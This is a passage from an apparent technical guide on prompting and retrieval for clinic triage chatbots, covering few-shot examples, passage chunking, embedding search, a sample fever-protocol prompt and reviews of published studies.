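Their experiments support the concern. They tested five open models, from the Qwen3 series and a family trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, on difficult mathematics and science questions. For each question, they retrieved similar problems with full, high-quality reasoning as examples. Every model did worse with these examples than without them, and accuracy fell further as more were added. On the mathematics test, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on the science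 test were smaller, at 4–8% with three examples.

The model went wrong partly because the examples closely resembled the questions. In one case, both used the digits 1 to 8, but the example was about making the difference between two numbers small and the question was about divisibility by 22. The model copied the example's step of splitting the digits into two groups with equal sums, which did not solve the new problem.

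The examples still helped when Wang and colleagues changed how the model used them. The model compared the example with the new question, extracted the methods that might carry over, and then solved the question without the example's solution in view. On the mathematics test, this raised the score of OpenAI's o1-mini by 2.7 points over answering directly. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48%.

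Karim and Uzuner's results with GPT-5.2, a later and much stronger model, are also more encouraging. They measured performance by *F*₁, which combines precision (the share of the model's entries that were correct) with recall (the share of the correct entries that it found):

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Adding examples raised GPT-5.2's *F*₁ from 77.32% to 80.27%. Recall rose from 73% to 82%, while precision fell from 82% to 79%, so the model recorded more correct items but also more incorrect ones. The *F*₁ of Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout rose more, from 61.28% to 72.46%, with gains in both recall and precision.

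These findings are compatible because examples serve different purposes in the tasks studied. A strong model can often solve a mathematics problem on its own, and somebody else's solution may distract it. But it can't work out how a particular hospital records its observations, or that a particular clinic wants a same-day call from anyone without a thermometer. A protocol consists largely of such local decisions, so examples may remain useful even as models get better at reasoning. This is an inference, since neither study involved a conversation with a patient.

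For now, a developer using a reasoning model would sensibly start with the written rules alone and run the checklist. The developer can then add examples of finished replies, without sample reasoning, and keep them only if the pass rate improves on the tests that matter most. The developer needs to repeat the comparison when the model changes, because examples that helped the old model may make the new one perform worse.

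### Choosing a set for the protocol

Single replies are short and easy for a clinician to check, and they suit steps where one message determines the answer, as in example A. But example B asks only about chills and doesn't show that the assistant must then ask about redness and discharge before giving any advice. A whole dialogue can show this, but it takes up more of the prompt and contains more incidental detail for the model to copy. Filienko and colleagues used both kinds but did not test them separately, so there is little evidence on the best mixture. For the fever protocol, a reasonable start would be several single replies and one dialogue that goes through all three questions.

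Typical cases are the least valuable examples, because a capable model with clear instructions will probably handle them anyway. The places where clinicians had to make a decision are more useful:

- A patient with a temperature of 38.1 °C asks whether she may take a shower. The assistant gives the fixed direction and does not discuss showers.
- A patient has a temperature of exactly 38.0 °C. The assistant asks about chills.
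- A patient has no thermometer. The assistant tells her to call the clinic the same day.
- A patient with a normal temperature "might" have chills but has no redness or discharge. The assistant asks all three questions and then tells her to call the clinic the same day.
- A patient whom the assistant has already sent for immediate care asks what to do about her temperature in the meantime. The assistant repeats the direction and offers help with acting on it.
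- A patient with a normal temperature answers all three questions with a clear no. The assistant explains what to monitor and when to call.

The set needs the last case, the ordinary one. If every example ends in a referral, the model may begin to refer everyone, the fault Deng and colleagues found in their headache system. Examples of refusal need the same balance. In the gene study, half of the examples showed the model answering "not applicable", once to a list of nonsense words and once to an empty input. The set as a whole did not help either GPT model complete more of its tasks. A clinic should pair each example of declining or escalating with a similar case in which the assistant carries on as normal.

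The example cases should not reappear unchanged in the tests, because a model can pass them by copying the answers it was shown. Its results would then be weak evidence of how it handles a patient who reports 38.2 °C in different words.

The developer also has to decide whether to use the same examples for every patient or have a search program pick the most similar ones for each message. Karim and Uzuner used a program that ranked 122 completed records, mainly by how closely each transcript resembled the new one, and performance was best with thirty examples in the prompt. But they compared these examples with none, not with a fixed set. Since each prompt held nearly a quarter of the collection, much of the gain may have come from the number of examples rather than the selection. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues compared selecting examples by similarity, diversity and complexity with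 choosing them at random, and no method reliably beat using no examples.

Choosing examples by similarity is risky for triage because messages with similar wording can belong to different branches. If a patient with a temperature of 37.4 °C asks about a shower, the message resembles the first example in the list above, and the model might copy that example's direction to get immediate medical attention. Failing to give that direction to a patient who needs it would be worse. Automatic selection also makes the prompt harder to check. Choosing four examples from a collection of forty allows 91,390 different sets, before counting their order, and clinicians could review only a tiny fraction of them. A protocol this small does not need such a large collection, so a fixed set is better. Clinicians can read all of it, and testers can run the checklist with the same examples the model will use to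 answer patients.

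## Setting up retrieval over the protocol

A program that picks examples or protocol passages by their similarity to a patient's message may show the model the wrong branch of the protocol. Developers still use retrieval because a clinic's thresholds and local rules are probably missing from the model's training data, and the clinic's documents may be too long to fit in a prompt. Before patients send any messages, a program has to split the documents into passages and store each one in a form it can compare with a message.

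### Cutting the document into passages

The crudest method cuts the text whenever it reaches a set length. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) compared this with three methods that follow the meaning of the text, using textbook chapters on recovery from nose surgery, thirty common patient questions, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. The best method kept adding sentences to a passage while they stayed on the same topic, up to about 500 words, then added a short heading at the top. Two doctors rated 50% of the model's answers fully accurate with this method, compared with 13% with fixed-length passages. The fixed-length cuts had separated instructions from their timing and safety conditions.

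The best-performing method changed both the passage boundaries and the headings, so the study can't show how much each contributed. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* also found that search worked better when the text was split by meaning, but it tested this on only ten questions. The search succeeded on all ten, compared with eight when the passages had a fixed length.

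A protocol is easier to split into passages than a textbook because clinicians have already divided it into steps. But all five steps of the fever protocol should stay in one passage, because step 3 begins with "Otherwise", which is unclear without the temperature threshold in step 2. The passage should also include the clinicians' decisions about missing thermometers and unclear answers.

Longer documents need a general rule for splitting the text. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a system to search 300 British guidelines. They cut the text at its headings, split any section longer than 600 tokens, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. Where they split a section, they repeated 50 tokens on both sides of the cut so that a sentence at the boundary would keep its context. A clinic could use similar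 sizes, as long as no cut separates a condition from its action.

Each passage should also be labelled with the name of its guide, its step and its version date. Without the guide's name, the line in Stacey's dry-mouth guide that rates any fever above 38 °C as red would look like a rule for every patient. The date lets the clinic find and delete old passages when a threshold changes.

### Comparing the message with the passages

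An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity. For a message *q* and a passage *d*, it is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖) = Σ *qᵢdᵢ* / (√Σ *qᵢ*² × √Σ *dᵢ*²)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point the same way score 1. Lewis and colleagues scaled every vector to length one in advance, so the denominator is 1 and only the numerator has to be computed.

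A high similarity score means that two texts are about the same thing, not that the passage applies to the patient. Lewis and colleagues illustrate the measure with a question about whether to consider a clot-dissolving treatment for someone who has had symptoms for a month. It scores 0.95 against a recommendation that limits the treatment to people with symptoms for less than 14 days. The search has found the right text, but the model still has to apply the 14-day limit, which rules the treatment out for this patient.

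Keyword search, an older alternative, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight, which makes it useful for drug names and product codes. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, it ranked the right passage first for 48% of questions, while the best embedding model did so for 72%. Combining the two ranked the right passage first for 70% of questions and in the top ten for 98.9%, compared with 98.5% for the embedding model alone. A clinic can therefore start with embeddings alone and add keyword search if its tests show the system misses exact names.

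### Choosing what goes into the prompt

The program ranks the passages by similarity and keeps the top *k*, a number with no standard value. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Accurate Retrieval of Patient Information* used three because its documents were about two pages long. Gomez-Cabello and colleagues used five, to balance covering the answer against adding irrelevant text, and Lewis and colleagues used ten. For a protocol, a missing step is usually worse than an unnecessary paragraph, so it makes sense to start with a large *k* and reduce it if the model starts including instructions from other branches.

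A developer can also set a similarity threshold, below which the program discards a passage even if that leaves fewer than *k*. A threshold that works for one embedding model may be wrong for another, because their scores can fall in different ranges. The safest way to choose a threshold is to have clinicians match realistic messages to the passages each message requires, then set the threshold low enough to keep those passages.

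Reranking is a second, more careful comparison. An embedding model processes the message and the passage separately, but a reranker takes both together and scores how well the passage answers the message. This is slower, so Lewis and colleagues reranked only the top 15 candidates. Reranking raised the share of questions with the right passage in first place from 70% to 81%. In *Derivation Prompting* (2026), the collection had fewer than a hundred passages, so every one could be compared with the question in this way, and the results were consistently better than with embeddings. Many clinics' protocols are no larger, so these clinics could skip the embedding search.

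Lewis and colleagues' complete system had the right passage in its top ten for 99.1% of questions. The test was easier than real use because an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, had written each question from the passage meant to answer it, so the two resembled each other. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, used 100 real questions from patients and 100 exam-style cases, and had medical experts judge the top 16 passages for each. Only 22% of the passages contained a fact that the answer needed, and for 31% of the questions none did. The collection they searched was a broad mixture of medical texts, so a clinic searching its own booklet should do better than that, but it shouldn't expect 99%.

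### When the search finds nothing relevant

Lewis and colleagues told the model to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" if the passages did not help. They did not test whether the model gave this reply to questions outside the guidelines.

Other evidence suggests that models are poor at declining to answer when the retrieved text is insufficient. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked several models general-knowledge questions with and without retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of the questions without the text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without it and 19% with it. Much of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, which gives models more information to answer from. But when the text did not contain enough information, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined. These are 2024 models,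 and newer ones may be more cautious.

If no passage passes the threshold, program code can send a reply that clinicians have written, such as one giving the clinic's phone number, without calling the model. This catches only questions that are far from anything in the collection, because a passage on the right topic can score well and still lack the answer. An empty search must not end a triage conversation. If a patient who feels hot asks about something the booklet doesn't cover, the assistant still has to ask for her temperature.

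### Resemblance and requirement

Suppose a clinic's catheter booklet has passages on showering, flushing (rinsing the catheter with fluid) and fever. A patient writes, "I feel hot after the flush, can I still shower?" The program keeps two passages. The similarities below are illustrative.

| Passage | Similarity | In the prompt when *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Showering with a catheter | 0.72 | Yes |
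| Flushing the catheter | 0.68 | Yes |
| Fever protocol | 0.61 | No |

If a patient asks about showering and mentions that she feels hot, retrieval may fail to give the model the fever protocol. The model will then probably explain how to keep the dressing dry, and every sentence may agree with the booklet. But the fever protocol begins when a patient reports feeling hot, so the model should ask for her temperature first and answer the shower question later.

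The search worked as designed. Most of her message is about flushing and showering, so the program found the passages on those subjects. Similarity search finds text that resembles the question, but following a protocol requires the text that applies to the patient's situation. Kim and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way, saying that the evidence a medical answer needs often emerges from clinical reasoning and may not resemble the question.

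Adjusting the settings doesn't solve this. With *k* = 3, the fever protocol would reach the prompt this time, but it could fall to fifth place if a patient also mentioned her dressing and a train journey. A threshold of 0.65 would exclude it at any *k*. A reranker might not help either, because the showering passage is the best answer to the question she asked.

Published research gives limited guidance on setting up retrieval over a protocol, since most of it concerns systems that answer questions. Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, reviewed 67 medical and nursing systems that use retrieval and found few that fitted real clinical workflows.

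One fix is to have program code record which step the conversation has reached and fetch that step's text by its label, whatever the patient has just written. Lee and colleagues built their catheter chatbot around a similar combination of retrieval and code. But looking up passages by step works only once the protocol has started. The patient's message about the shower is her first, so the system must still recognise "I feel hot" as the trigger.

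The clinic can cover that gap by putting its safety rules in every prompt, regardless of what the search returns. One rule might be, "If the patient mentions feeling hot, chills or shivering, ask for her temperature before answering anything else." A rule like this adds few words, but the list must stay short, or it will become a second protocol that someone has to keep consistent with the first.

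The developer can also change the search query. A program could split the message into "I feel hot", "after the flush" and "can I still shower?" and search for each part separately. The search for "I feel hot" should then put the fever protocol at the top. Kim and colleagues had a model reason about the case and used that reasoning as the search query. They combined this with a filter for irrelevant passages and tested the combination on 27 difficult published cases. The top eight passages then covered 41% of the essential facts, up from 34%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage rose from five to six. In one case the model suspected the wrong infection, and the search found no evidence for the right one. A model that mistook the patient's message for a question about hygiene could misdirect the search in the same way.

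Some systems retrieve only when the model's confidence is low. *A temporally Anchored Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery* (Atri, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for questions about weight-loss surgery, which also checks answers against surgical protocols, including for missing follow-up. Specialists rated its answers higher than those of the same models without these additions. This design is reasonable for general medical knowledge, but a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it needs to look up a local rule. A model may be highly confident that 38.0 °C is a fever when the clinic in the worked example has decided that it is not.

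### Putting the whole protocol in the prompt

The fever protocol fits on one page, so the simplest fix is for the developer to put the full text in every prompt instead of searching it for passages. This ensures that the prompt always includes the right passage.

Whether it is practical to put the whole protocol in the prompt depends on its length. The guidelines that Lewis and colleagues used average 9,611 words, or roughly 13,000 tokens. One of them would fit easily in the prompt of GPT-4.1, which accepts up to a million tokens. All 300 would come to nearly four million tokens and would not fit. A long prompt also costs more and takes longer to process at every turn of the conversation.

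Studies of long documents mostly support using the full text when it fits. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons, which found that full text is generally more accurate than retrieval but much more expensive. But *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) notes that recent studies contradict one another and that models may use information less well when it is in the middle of a long prompt. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) reports that full text is better when the evidence is spread across documents, while retrieval is better when the evidence is sparse and the search is accurate. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) has a model choose between the two, with instructions to prefer the full text only if the document fits and the question needs information from several sections.

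A protocol usually meets both conditions. The correct reply depends on the opening trigger, the threshold, the exceptions and the answers so far, and these may be in different parts of the document. Some evidence also comes from patient advice. Incze and colleagues describe a study of 83 prescription scenarios in which researchers added patient information leaflets to the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model. Of the prompts tested, this one reduced critical medication errors the most.

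A model with the guideline in its prompt may still not choose what an expert would. *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression* tested GPT-4 Turbo on 50 sets of case descriptions for which experts in bipolar disorder had named the best next medicines. With recent treatment guidelines in its prompt, the model put the experts' best choice first in 508 of 1,000 cases. Some of the disagreement may arise because guidelines can allow several treatments where an expert prefers one, so the figure measures agreement with experts rather than adherence to the guidelines. Prescribing for bipolar depression also takes far more judgement than a simple protocol step such as asking for a temperature.

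Retrieved text can make a strong model worse. In a revised version of their study, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model. Ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. With the improved search and filter, it still scored a point lower on the exam questions than without retrieval. The researchers suggest that the model already knew most of what the passages contained, so irrelevant passages hurt more than relevant ones helped. They add that this doesn't make retrieval unnecessary for local protocols, which a model can't have learned in training.

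For the catheter service, the fever protocol and the safety rules belong in every prompt, and search is best used only for background material such as advice on showering. A service with many protocols, like the eighteen in Stacey's booklet, can't always include them all. It can select a protocol and insert it whole, so that the model at least receives complete branches. But selecting the protocol is still a retrieval problem, and a patient with both a dry mouth and a fever needs two guides whose thresholds differ. Clinicians have to decide which guide takes priority before the system goes into use.

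### Finding out what went wrong

A wrong reply can have three causes, and each needs a different fix. The search may have missed the required passage, the passage may not contain enough to determine the reply, or the model may have ignored or contradicted the passage.

Missed passages are the easiest retrieval error to measure. Clinicians mark which passage each test message requires, and the developer counts how often that passage reaches the prompt. Checking only whether the retrieved passages are relevant can miss this error. In the shower example, both retrieved passages are relevant, but the required one is missing.

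Joren and colleagues provide a useful test for whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer a question. The context is sufficient if the passages have the information needed for a plausible, definite answer. That answer doesn't have to be correct, so someone can apply the test without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied it with 93% accuracy to 115 examples that people had labelled.

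When applying the definition to a protocol, a tester should ask whether the prompt contains enough to determine what the assistant must do next with this patient. By that standard, the showering and flushing passages are insufficient. The showering passage is enough to answer "can I still shower?", but answering that question is the mistake. A copy of the fever protocol is also insufficient if it lacks the rule for patients without a thermometer and the patient has just said she doesn't own one.

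Joren and colleagues found that models still answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context correctly, so they did not recommend declining all of them. They combined the sufficiency test with the model's confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among the questions the model answered by 2–10%. A triage service should be stricter, because it has no use for a guess that happens to be right and can direct the patient to a nurse instead.

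The model may also receive the right passage and leave part of it out. Seven clinicians rated the answers that Lewis and colleagues' system gave to 70 questions. According to an automated check, the ten passages in the prompt contained everything relevant. Each clinician still judged an average of one answer from GPT-4.1 and three from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, to be unsafe, mainly because they lacked detail, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. Both models scored above 99% on an automated measure of faithfulness, which measures only whether the passages support what an answer contains. In the fever protocol, an assistant that asks about chills and redness but omits discharge would be perfectly faithful by this measure and would fail test 6.

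To measure omissions, Kim and colleagues listed the essential facts for each question and compared how many appeared in answers with and without retrieval.

| What happened to the evidence for a fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
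| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

In the bottom row, where the search missed the evidence for a fact, both models were less likely to mention that fact than if they had received no passages, apparently because other text displaced it. The difference between the top two rows is harder to interpret, because an answer that mentions a fact is also more likely to cite the passage containing it.

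A citation doesn't prove that the model used a passage correctly. In one answer, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety. For each model, more than half of the retrieved passages it cited were irrelevant.

If the exact wording matters, the system can display the passage itself. Lewis and colleagues describe a chatbot for a London hospital that shows only word-for-word extracts from its guidelines, so the model cannot rephrase or invent anything. That would suit the fixed direction to get immediate medical attention, but if the system retrieved the showering passage instead, an exact extract would still be the wrong reply.

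To find the cause of a failure, the developer can add the required passage to the prompt by hand and run the message again several times. If the replies become correct, the search was probably at fault. If they don't, a clinician should read only what the model received and try to work out the next step. If the clinician can't, the passage has a gap, and rewriting it will help more than changing the search. If the clinician can, the model failed to follow text it already had, and better retrieval won't fix that.

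## Combining examples and passages in one prompt

A model may misuse even the right passage. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) found that models still made errors when given authoritative passages and clinician-vetted questions. Worked examples may help by showing the model how to use a passage, but the developer then has to fit the examples, passages, rules and conversation into one prompt.

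### A complete prompt for the fever protocol

In this illustration, which is not medical advice, a patient feels hot after flushing her catheter, so she asks whether she can shower. She later reports a temperature of 37.6 °C. The last part of the prompt summarises the conversation, but a working system would insert the actual messages.

> ROLE
>
> You answer messages from patients who have a catheter at home, on behalf of their clinic.
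>
> RULES
>
> 1. If a patient mentions feeling hot, chills or shivering, ask for their temperature before answering anything else.
> 2. Follow the fever protocol in order and ask one question at a time. Leave the patient's other questions until step 4 or 5 is complete.
> 3. If an example or a background passage disagrees with the protocol, follow the protocol.
>
> FEVER PROTOCOL, version of 2 November 2026
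>
> Step 1. Ask for the temperature. If the patient cannot take it, go to step 4.
>
> Step 2. If it is above 38.0 °C, write exactly: "Your temperature is above 38 °C. Please get immediate medical attention." Then ask no more assessment questions and give no self-care advice. You may repeat the direction or help the patient act on it.
>
> Step 3. If it is 38.0 °C or below, ask about chills, and about redness and discharge at the catheter site. Ask about all three, even if the first answer is yes.
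>
> Step 4. If any answer is not a clear no, or there is no temperature, tell the patient to call the clinic today.
>
> Step 5. If all three answers are a clear no, tell the patient to keep checking their temperature and the catheter site, to call the clinic if chills, redness or discharge appear, and to get immediate medical attention if their temperature goes above 38 °C.
>
> EXAMPLES
>
> - 38.1 °C, and she asks about a shower: "Your temperature is above 38 °C. Please get immediate medical attention."
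> - Exactly 38.0 °C: "Thanks for checking. Have you had any chills or shivering?"
> - No thermometer: "Please call the clinic today and tell them you feel hot but can't take your temperature."
> - 37.3 °C, "maybe" chills, no redness or discharge: "As you may have had chills, please call the clinic today."
> - Already told to get immediate medical attention, and she asks how to cool down: "Please get immediate medical attention. Do you have someone who can take you?"
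> - 36.8 °C and three clear noes: "Good. Keep an eye on your temperature and the catheter site. Call us if you notice chills, redness or discharge, and get immediate medical attention if you go above 38 °C."
>
> BACKGROUND PASSAGES
>
> Catheter booklet, "Showering", March 2026: Cover the dressing with a waterproof film before a shower.
>
> Catheter booklet, "Flushing", March 2026: Wash your hands before you flush the catheter.
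>
> CURRENT STEP
>
> Step 3. Temperature 37.6 °C. Still to ask: chills, redness, discharge.
>
> CONVERSATION
>
> The patient felt hot after flushing her catheter and asked if she could still shower. The assistant asked for her temperature, and she answered 37.6 °C.
>
> Write the next reply.

The correct reply asks about chills and leaves the shower for later. Clinicians write the role, rules, protocol and examples. Code adds the background passages, the current step and the conversation at every turn.

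The protocol and the passages supply the content, such as the threshold, the three signs and the advice about the dressing. Without the passages, the model would have to guess what this clinic says about dressings. The examples show how to use the content, including that a question about a shower doesn't delay an urgent direction and that "maybe" leads to a call to the clinic. If the prompt had no examples, the model would still have the rules but would have to infer how they apply to an awkward message.

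Examples can also help with the search itself. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system that uses them to show a model how to turn a patient's message into a clinician's question of about 15 words. The examples raised the score for preserving medical terms from 9.20 to 17.20. Searching for evidence with the short question instead of the patient's own words raised precision from 51% to 61% but lowered recall from 74% to about 64%. That trade could be bad for a triage service, because the short question might leave out details such as "I feel hot".

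### Order and length

The prompt begins with the parts that stay the same and ends with the parts that change. Clinicians can then review the fixed text as a single document, and the current step and latest message come just before the reply. Many providers also charge less for an opening that is identical across calls. There is little direct evidence that this order produces better replies, so a developer should test a few alternatives with the checklist.

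All the parts, plus the reply, must fit within the model's limit:

role and rules + protocol + examples + passages + current step + conversation + reply ≤ limit

The fever prompt is roughly 650 tokens, which is tiny for a model that accepts a million, but smaller limits can still be a problem. Chen, Ruan and Chen (2025), in *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, kept within 4,096 tokens. Ten passages of 600 tokens, the largest size Lewis and colleagues allowed, would exceed that limit even without any rules.

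Chen and colleagues summarised patients' earlier hospital records and, if the text was still too long, dropped the oldest records first. Dropping the oldest text makes sense for a medical history but could be dangerous in a fever conversation, because patients usually report their temperature early. The "current step" part of the prompt therefore repeats the temperature. If the prompt is too long, the background passages should be removed first, and the protocol should always stay.

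### When an example is out of date

Suppose the clinic adopts the threshold in Stacey's guide, so that exactly 38.0 °C now counts as a fever. If someone edits the protocol but forgets the examples, the second example will show the wrong step, and the first and last will still contain the old threshold. Examples close to a threshold are the most useful for teaching it, but they are also the first to become wrong when it changes.

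One wrong example in a prompt can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four small Qwen3 and Llama 3 models puzzles whose rule they could learn only from the examples, such as which arithmetic operation to apply. Corrupting one example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also contained seven correct examples, and the size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position. When the corruption changed a right answer from Qwen3-4B to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted example's rule 81% of the time.

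The effect would probably be smaller for the fever protocol, because the prompt also states the threshold in words. But models don't always follow written instructions when other text in the prompt conflicts with them. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a written procedure and a retrieved passage that partly contradicted it. In one case, the procedure required vegan cooking and the passage was a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. Across ten fields, including medical decisions, the models gave valid answers 26% of the time with a contradictory passage and 73–78% with a compatible one.

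Most of that gap exists because the compatible passages helped, since the models gave valid answers only 33% of the time with no passage. Contradictory passages mainly harmed the four models with 14 billion weights or fewer. The other five, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, did about as badly with a contradictory passage as with none. Reversing the order of the procedure and the passage did not change the overall pattern, so moving the protocol elsewhere in the prompt is unlikely to resolve a conflict between them.

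Neither experiment tested an outdated example alongside an updated protocol. Rule 3 in the fever prompt specifies which to follow, but it is only another instruction, so the clinic shouldn't depend on it. It is safer to keep the contradiction out of the prompt. The clinic can label each example with the steps it illustrates and the protocol version it matches. When a clinician changes a step, code can remove the examples labelled with that step until someone has checked them. The protocol has only 29 routes, so a short program could also work out the correct step for each example and flag any mismatch.

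Examples can also be wrong from the start. Filienko's thesis includes the full prompt for a chatbot for people with tuberculosis in Argentina. One example tells a patient to take more than 4 grams of Tylenol a day, apparently because the word "no" is missing from the Spanish. Four grams is the usual daily maximum for an adult. Another example answers a question about paracetamol by saying that coffee is fine.

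The same prompt includes an instruction to address patients as *vos*, the informal "you" in Argentina, but its examples use the formal *usted*, and so did the chatbot. The examples may not have caused this, since a version without them also used *usted*. Still, a clinician who compared each example with the instructions would probably have noticed all three problems.

### Comparing the combination with each part

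To find out whether examples and retrieval work better together, researchers need to test four prompts: one with neither, one with only examples, one with only retrieved passages, and one with both. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They used the notes of 24,491 surgical patients at a hospital in Taiwan and tested the prompts on 4,899 of them. The retrieved passages came from an anaesthesia textbook.

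The model assigned each patient to one of five anaesthetic risk classes, from healthy to not expected to survive without the operation, and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital within 30 days of surgery. The table gives the *F*₁ scores for the two tasks.

| Task | Neither | Examples only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk class | 0.424 | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.841 |
| Death within 30 days | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.237 | 0.466 |

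Combining examples and retrieval gave the highest score in both tasks. For risk class, examples alone added 0.210 and retrieval alone added 0.231, which sum to 0.441. Together they added 0.417, so the gains roughly add up. For deaths, examples alone added 0.044 and retrieval alone added 0.193, which sum to 0.237, but together they added 0.422.

The reported score for risk class with the combined prompt may be wrong. Chen and colleagues used a version of *F*₁ that must equal accuracy when each patient receives exactly one class, because every mistake counts once as a false positive for one class and once as a missed case for another. The two figures agree for the other three prompts, but for the combination the paper gives an *F*₁ of 0.841 and an accuracy of 0.741. If the lower figure is right, the combination gained 0.317, which is well below the sum of the separate gains from examples and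 passages but still more than either gain alone.

Based on the rates in the paper, 96 of the 4,899 patients died.

| Prompt | Deaths predicted (of 96) | False alarms (of 4,803) | Recall + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54 | 2,333 | 0.08 |
| Examples only | 84 | 1,732 | 0.51 |
| Retrieval only | 68 | 410 | 0.62 |
| Both | 90 | 200 | 0.90 |

Examples did more to increase the number of deaths the model predicted, and retrieval did more to reduce false alarms. With so few deaths, *F*₁ stays low until most of the false alarms are gone, so it rises only a little when examples help the model predict 30 more deaths. The last column instead adds recall to specificity (the share of survivors the model classified correctly) and subtracts one, so guessing scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 1. On this measure, the separate gains of 0.44 and 0.55 add up to more than the combined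 gain of 0.82. Combining examples and retrieval gives the best score on both measures, but whether they reinforce each other depends on the measure.

Examples also made a large difference in a study of nursing records. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Identification of Nursing Diagnoses and Interventions From Nursing Records*, had models label notes from a Chinese intensive care unit with standard nursing terms. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had these *F*₁ scores on 100 records that three senior nurses had labelled:

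| Prompt | Diagnoses | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval or examples | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Retrieved terms | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Retrieved terms and examples | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The model could hardly do the task without the list of terms, just as it couldn't follow a clinic's protocol it hadn't seen. Adding examples to the list helped more with diagnoses than with interventions. Li and colleagues point out that notes usually name an intervention with a plain verb such as "turn" or "monitor", while a nurse often has to infer a diagnosis from several clues. This fits the idea that passages supply the content and examples show how to apply it.

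But the examples in this study also came from a search, which found the five entries most similar to each piece of text among 1,500 records that people had already labelled. The records came from different patients than the test notes, but nurses in one unit often write similar notes, so the model may sometimes have copied the labels from a close match. The comparison also measures only the effect of adding examples to a prompt with retrieved passages, so it doesn't show how much the passages would add to a prompt with examples.

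Both studies resemble step 2 of the fever protocol more than a whole conversation. In both, the model receives a complete note and chooses from a fixed list, so a few examples can illustrate much of what it has to do. In a conversation, a patient reveals information a little at a time, and the model has to notice what is still missing. Many replies may be acceptable, so the full range is harder to show in examples. A mistake also affects what follows. For example, a patient who is told she may shower might never mention her chills. The results are a good reason to try the combination in a chatbot, but they don't show how much it will help there.

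### The caregiver trial

*Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (Wang, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of chatbots in conversations with real users. The trial continued Filienko and colleagues' work on few-shot examples for problem-solving therapy. A clinical psychologist and nurses wrote the prompts. The team built nine configurations and chose four after an internal study.

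All four configurations included few-shot examples. The second added motivational interviewing to the instructions and examples. The third added chain analysis, in which a therapist helps someone trace the events, thoughts and feelings that led to a problem behaviour. This configuration retrieved instructions for chain analysis, so the passages supplied a procedure rather than medical facts. The fourth was similar to the third but ran on a different model.

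The researchers recruited 37 caregivers through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and analysed data from 28. Each caregiver talked to all four chatbots in random order, for five minutes and at least eight turns, then rated each chatbot's empathy and their therapeutic alliance, or working relationship, with it.

| Configuration | Model | Clinical content | Retrieval | Empathy (0–6) | Alliance (0–40) |
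|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | Problem-solving therapy | No | 4.79 | 29.64 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | Motivational interviewing added | No | 5.00 | 31.93 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | Chain analysis added | Yes | 4.82 | 32.18 |
| 4 | Llama 3 70B | As in configuration 3 | Yes | 5.21 | 32.51 |

Configuration 4 had the highest average on both scales, and the two configurations with retrieval had the highest averages for alliance. But the differences between the four were not statistically significant for total empathy (*p* = 0.43) or total alliance (*p* = 0.52). No pair of configurations differed significantly on any of the caregivers' ratings either. The caregivers gave all four chatbots high scores for empathy, which left little room for one to score much higher than the others.

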